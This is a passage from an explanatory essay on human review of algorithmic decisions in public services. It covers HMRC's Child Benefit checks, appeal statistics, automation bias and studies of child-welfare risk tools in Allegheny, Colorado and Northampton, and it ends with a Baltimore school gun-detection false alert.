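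| UK Child Benefit, 2025 | The family, whose payments stop with the first letter | That they live in the UK, with four kinds of evidence |
| UK Child Benefit, from March 2026 | HMRC, for at least the first month | That they live in the UK, with two kinds of evidence, if HMRC's own records don't show it |

HMRC's new procedure comes closest to an error-tolerant process, and it seems to be cheap. Child Benefit for one child is about £117 a month at the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week. Paying the 9,010 ineligible families for one extra month would have cost about £1.1 million if each had one child, or about £1.8 million if each had two. HMRC estimates that it saved £60 million from the same 23,794 cases, and it could also have tried to recover the extra payments.

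HMRC had compared its method with asking all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their claims regularly. It thought that, by comparison, the scheme would place only a small extra administrative burden on the eligible families it affected. The comparison left out the option HMRC adopted in 2026, which was to ask the same families the same question without first stopping their payments.

Practical reasons alone can justify shifting the burden of proof. HMRC already held the payroll records that cleared 5,327 families, and checking them was easier than having parents collect letters from a school and a doctor. But a parent is better placed to explain a cancelled holiday. It makes sense for the authority to check its own records first and ask the family only about what is missing.

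A grade that decides a university place is hard to keep provisional. This is easier in Texas, where rescored results arrive during the summer. A school there could wait for the second score before putting a pupil with a borderline fail in a remedial class.

### What appeal rates show

Authorities often cite low numbers of appeals or complaints as a sign that a system works. HMRC told the National Audit Office that complaints had stayed low and that by April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. This averaged about £63 each and went to fewer than one in 250 of the families whose payments HMRC had wrongly stopped. Parents had to show financial loss or distress to receive it.

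HMRC handled more than 22,500 telephone calls about the scheme, nearly one for every family in it. Parents did what was quick and might get their money back, and very few later claimed compensation. Compensation claims alone would therefore understate how many parents minded.

In the 2024 pilot, HMRC stopped 3,656 payments and later found that 1,411 of these families, or 39%, were eligible. It considered the pilot a success and saw the other 61% as a reason to keep stopping payments immediately. There was no public outcry, probably because the families, a few hundred in each part of the country, didn't know one another and each assumed theirs was the only mistake.

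A family has to take several steps before its complaint appears in the statistics. Suppose an office makes 1,000 wrong decisions. If half the families realise that something is wrong, half of those know that they can appeal, and half of those do, the office receives 125 appeals, and its statistics don't distinguish the other 875 mistakes from correct decisions.

Those who appeal are also not representative of those who don't. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025 and neighbouring Arlington submitted 4,370, according to the Star-Telegram. If the state's count included both, two of Texas's roughly 1,200 districts made about 45% of all the requests. Arlington paid more than $200,000 for its rescores, The Dallas Express reports. That is close to $50 per test, so it may be the bill before any refunds. Pupils in other districts may have had essays marked just as badly but not rescored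 because their superintendent did not want to spend the money.

The principal of Thomas Jefferson High, where most pupils come from low-income families, told The Dallas Morning News that parents there were unlikely to risk $50 on a second opinion on a grade. His pupils got one because the district risked the money instead. In the Netherlands, the parents with the largest debts had the most reason to go to court, but they were probably also the least able to afford a lawyer.

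No simple rule can correct for differences in who appeals, because the bias can go either way. If mostly families with strong cases appeal, the share who win will overstate how often the authority is wrong. If mostly confident and persistent parents appeal, some of their cases will be weak, and the share who win may understate it.

Checking decisions without waiting for a complaint avoids most of this problem. When HMRC went back to its payroll records in the autumn of 2025, it restored payments to 5,327 families, whether or not they had telephoned. Texas now does something similar for pupils who are one point short, even if their parents have never heard of a rescore.

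## Evidence on whether human review corrects errors

A parent who asks for human review assumes that the reviewer will notice the software's errors. Whether the reviewer does depends on how carefully they look and how many wrong flags there are to find.

Suppose a council runs a predictive risk model on 10,000 families, and in 200 of them a child is at real risk. The model catches 80% of these, so it flags 160 and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,800 families, which adds 980 false positives. If *p* is the share of families at risk, *s* the share of them that the model catches and *f* the share of other families that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

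*ps* / (*ps* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 2% of families are at risk, and a tool flags 80% of them and 10% of the other families, then about 14% of the families it flags, or one in seven, are at risk.

A social worker reviews the flags before anyone visits. If she is careful, she clears 70% of the false flags but also wrongly clears 10% of the true ones. If she is in a hurry, she clears only 20% of the false flags and 5% of the true ones.

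| Stage | Families at risk | Other families | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's flags | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| After a careful review | 144 | 294 | 33% |
| After a hurried review | 152 | 784 | 16% |

Careful review spares 490 more families a needless investigation than hurried review does, but it also misses eight more families at risk, or about one for every 61 spared. People who agree on these numbers could still disagree about which reviewer they prefer. Neither reviewer finds the 40 families that the model missed, because neither sees their files.

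Careful review is slow, but it could still save the council time. If a careful review takes two hours, a hurried one ten minutes, and an investigation ten hours, reviewing all 1,140 flags carefully takes 2,090 hours longer than hurrying, but saves 4,980 hours by avoiding 498 investigations. A manager whose budget covers only the reviews may not notice this saving.

### Why reviewers follow the software

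Reviewers with too many files may be hurried, but automation bias can also affect people who have time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error caused by this bias. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong alert despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. Pilots in highly automated cockpits make omission errors when they rely on the instruments to alert them to problems.

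If social workers start to treat the absence of a flag as reassuring, they may overlook some of the 40 families they would have noticed before the council bought the model.

Earlier studies found that time pressure and complicated tasks make people rely too much on software, a tendency called automation bias, and that having to answer for their decisions makes them rely on it less. Most research on automation bias is about tasks like flying or medical diagnosis, where there is a right answer that a person could find. In forecasting, researchers have more often found that people rely too little on algorithms, as in the experiments on algorithm aversion by Dietvorst and his colleagues. Parents may therefore have more reason to worry about automation bias when a doctor checks an X-ray than when a social worker checks a risk score.

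### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study how reviewers respond to wrong scores in real cases. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child protection hotline have used a predictive risk model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help decide which reports to investigate. It scores each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will go into care is in the highest range, the tool labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, although a supervisor can still agree to drop it.

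For some time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, for instance by reading entries in a family's records as zero, and the screeners didn't know. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores that the screeners saw. They had data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, and excluded those that the law required the county to investigate.

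The screeners did not always follow the tool. They sent 66% of the reports with the "mandatory" label for investigation, and 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault, so they were somewhat more sceptical of the wrong labels. Some of the wrongly labelled families they sent for investigation may have needed it anyway, because a report with a correct score just below the threshold can still be serious.

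The screeners did better when the score was too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the families they investigated, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were better at recognising when the tool had understated danger than when it had overstated it. Screeners showed no clear pattern of correcting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. This matters to wrongly flagged families, who need a reviewer who can recognise a false alarm.

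Screeners could correct this fault because they had the original records. If the tool counted a mother's previous reports as zero, a screener could open her file and see them. HMRC's temporary staff stopped Child Benefit payments without looking at payroll records, so they could not catch errors this way. But checking the file doesn't help if the mistake is in the file, as it was with Diane's missed hospital appointments.

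De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that the screeners had time to look at the records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They ask whether new staff, who have never worked without a score, would do as well. If not, this could become a problem as the experienced screeners leave.

### Whether reviewers make decisions fairer

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) used data from the same county to compare the staff's actual decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone and sent every child with a score of 15 or more for investigation. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under the tool alone, but it was 9 points in practice.

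The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as several identity numbers for the same child, and sent them a new dataset. The table shows the corrected results from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
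|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held in the second analysis, but the finding about accuracy did not. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the staff who used it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the second, the staff were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. The researchers no longer claim that either is more accurate. They also point out that "accurate" here means predicting what the tool was built to predict, such as whether a child will go into care, and that staff have a different aim when they decide whether to investigate.

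Some of the 17.9-point gap comes from the threshold of 15, at which the tool would have sent 58% of children for investigation, while staff investigated under half. A higher threshold would have matched the county's capacity better and might have made the gap larger or smaller.

Staff did not necessarily set out to reduce the gap. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) gives the example of a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse, and who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The British parents who complained that social services keep their records for life would probably have approved of this approach.

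*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. It instead compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, staff were 11 points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in how often children were in care within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

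Two of these three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in the result. The corrected figures from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues also show the gap narrowing after the tool's introduction, but by only 0.7 points. These figures cover fewer years and count children instead of reports, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

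The two teams' conclusions are compatible, because staff can make fairer decisions than the tool would alone and still make fairer decisions with the tool than without it. But they suggest different things about whether staff discretion helps. Cheng and colleagues credit staff who departed from the tool's score. Rittenhouse and colleagues find that the gap fell mostly among high-risk reports, for which the tool recommends an investigation by default and staff have the least freedom.

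A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that fewer Black families are investigated, because the gap also narrows if staff investigate more white families. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that staff made fewer mistakes with both Black and white families, both in investigating when they shouldn't have and in failing to investigate when they should have. But they judge these decisions by whether the child later went into care, and the same agency has a large part in that outcome.

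### What people decide without a tool

Decisions made by people alone can also be biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before Allegheny introduced the tool, its staff were about 9 to 10 points more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. The size of this gap varied between workers, so a family's chances then depended partly on who took the call. This variation shrank once workers had the tool.

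People also miss children who are in danger. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, calculate from Californian data that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. Staff often have only a few minutes to decide, and no agency can visit every family.

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial to test whether a score would help social workers decide which reports to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county and lasted 17 months from November 2020. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to make these decisions, and they heard a full account of the latest report first. The researchers randomly assigned whether the team could then see the family's score, which predicted how likely the child was to go into care within two years. The team could ignore the score.

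Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose score the team could see. (Grimon and Mills gave 29% in an earlier version.) Teams investigated about the same share of reports with or without the score, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing different families to investigate. Judging by their notes, teams with the score didn't have to piece together the family's history and talked more about what had changed at home.

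The team did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The score did not include the latest report, which the team had just heard. A family with a long history could score 20 because of old reports, even if the new one described nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. Even with a score of 20, fewer than half of the children were predicted to go into care.

The result is encouraging but uncertain. On a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit, the children did slightly better, by 0.05 standard deviations. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise about one time in 22. The researchers chose the six measures before the trial but had not decided how to combine them. Only about 170 of the children were Black, too few to say much about race.

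Parents who ask for a human check might cite this trial, but it tested adding software to a human decision, and these parents usually want a human added to a decision made by software. Testing that directly would have required a third group of families for whom the score alone decided, which was neither legal nor practical. The researchers instead used the data to estimate how the score would have done alone, and concluded that the teams with the score did better than that. This is useful evidence, but unlike the fall in injuries, it depends on the researchers' assumptions.

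*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second randomised trial, with 4,752 reports in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

A fall in reports is an improvement if it means that fewer children are being harmed. But part of the fall could occur because nobody can report a parent for mistreating a child who no longer lives at home. The parents of those children might well dispute that the tool had improved matters. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which are less open to this objection.

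### When the second reviewer sees the same score

A family whose child is taken away can usually ask a court to review the case, and the court may be more independent than a supervisor, as it was in two of the British cases. But a judge who sees the risk score may also be influenced by it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated sentencing and pretrial release decisions. These suggest that seeing a risk score makes people give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

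That doesn't prove that the scores made their decisions worse, and the cases were about crime, not child protection. But if family judges react in the same way, a second review is less valuable. If two reviewers work independently and each misses 30% of wrongful removals, both miss only 9%. If the same score misleads them into missing the same cases, both miss 30%.

Caseworkers elsewhere may rely on software more than Allegheny's screeners did. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, published in 2023, draws on fieldwork in Wisconsin. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers spent two years studying a child welfare agency and found that caseworkers relied heavily on algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions. They were interested in how the tools affected staff's work and the fairness of the process, as well as whether particular results were wrong.

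Fieldwork can show how much people use a tool, but without a correct score for comparison, it is hard to tell when they were wrong to trust it. Still, the contrast with Allegheny is a reason not to generalise from one well-studied county. The same article cites an American Civil Liberties Union survey, which found in 2021 that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

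### Whether a human check excuses a bad system

Green thinks that requiring a human check can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents and found that they are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.

Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges depart from risk scores more readily, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

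Green also doubts the usual remedies. Automation bias can persist after training. Explanations, which many survey respondents want, can make a reviewer trust a wrong recommendation more. A right to request human review after a decision leaves it to families to find out about the decision and complain, often after it has done harm.

His second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a faulty system seem safe enough to use. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, it relied on their freedom to disagree with the score. If officials can't reliably correct a tool, the promise of oversight protects the agency that bought the tool, and the official who approved the wrong result gets the blame.

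HMRC's Child Benefit scheme fits this description fairly well, since HMRC could point to the staff who stopped each payment. The Dutch officials who checked claims without knowing why the model had picked them also gave families little protection.

Supporters of human review can reply that where it failed, it was done badly, and that it works if reviewers have time, the right information, the authority to disagree, and a record of what happens when they do. Allegheny's screeners had the original files, and the Colorado teams discussed each case and knew something that the software did not. Cheng and colleagues report that Allegheny caseworkers also make their own recommendation before they run the tool, so it can't influence their first impression. One respondent to the British imaging survey suggested that doctors work in the same order.

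This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from comparing places that differ in many ways. None of these studies randomly assigned some reviewers two hours and others ten minutes. De-Arteaga and colleagues say they could not test which conditions helped. Green acknowledges their finding that Allegheny's staff overrode many errors, and he wrote before either of the randomised trials had published results.

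Records of overrides are useful only if someone looks beyond the number of overrides. In the example of 1,140 flags, the careful reviewer clears 702, or 62%. A reviewer who cleared 62% of the flags at random would have the same override rate but would wrongly clear about 99 of the 160 families at risk, instead of 16. To tell these reviewers apart, the council would have to find out what happened to some of the families, or have a second person review a sample without seeing the first decision.

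Reviewers also need to know the outcomes of their decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before the tool was introduced, Allegheny's screeners never learned what happened to the families they had investigated or left alone. The screeners could have made the same mistake for years without finding out.

Green would still allow human checks and some government algorithms, but an agency would have to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A trial like Colorado's could provide some of that evidence. If an agency can't show that its reviewers catch mistakes, Green would not let it use the algorithm in their decisions. This is stricter than most parents ask for, since many would presumably accept a promise that somebody will check.

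### An alert that people had already cancelled

A good review can also fail because its result doesn't reach the people who act. On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers drew their guns on Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been holding a bag of crisps. Software that searches the school's camera images for guns had raised an alert, which staff had already reviewed and cancelled.

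Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The software, Omnilert, issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a Maryland Safe Schools facilitator with the county police review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local police station |
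| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Three people reviewed the image and reached the right answer within about two minutes. But the alert had gone to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to the state inspector general's report as described by The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened the text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image, but noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. The inspector general thought zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation message.

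The school system says it sends these alerts to principals only "for awareness purposes". It expects principals to contact its security office if they are worried. But a principal who sees what might be a gun, and doesn't know that anyone has ruled it out, has good reason to call the police. The school system's spokesperson at first said that the principal had followed the rules.

People often describe the alert as software mistaking a snack packet for a gun. The company attributed it to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen said the image that police showed him looked like a bag of crisps.

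Allen's grandfather believes race played a part, since Allen is Black. The inspector general found no bias and noted that the software does not consider race. But software can make more mistakes with some groups even without using race as an input. The school system could check for this by comparing how often the software raises false alerts about students of different races.

Human review usually stopped false alerts in these schools. The software had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police. Without the reviewers, the police might have had many more calls like the one involving Allen, who is now in therapy.

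The inspector general recommended more training, a review of how many people receive the alerts, and a switch from text messages to the company's app. The school system could also withhold each alert from principals until its reviewers have confirmed it. In this case, that would have delayed the alert by about two minutes and prevented the principal's call, but a two-minute delay might be too long if there were a real gun in the building.
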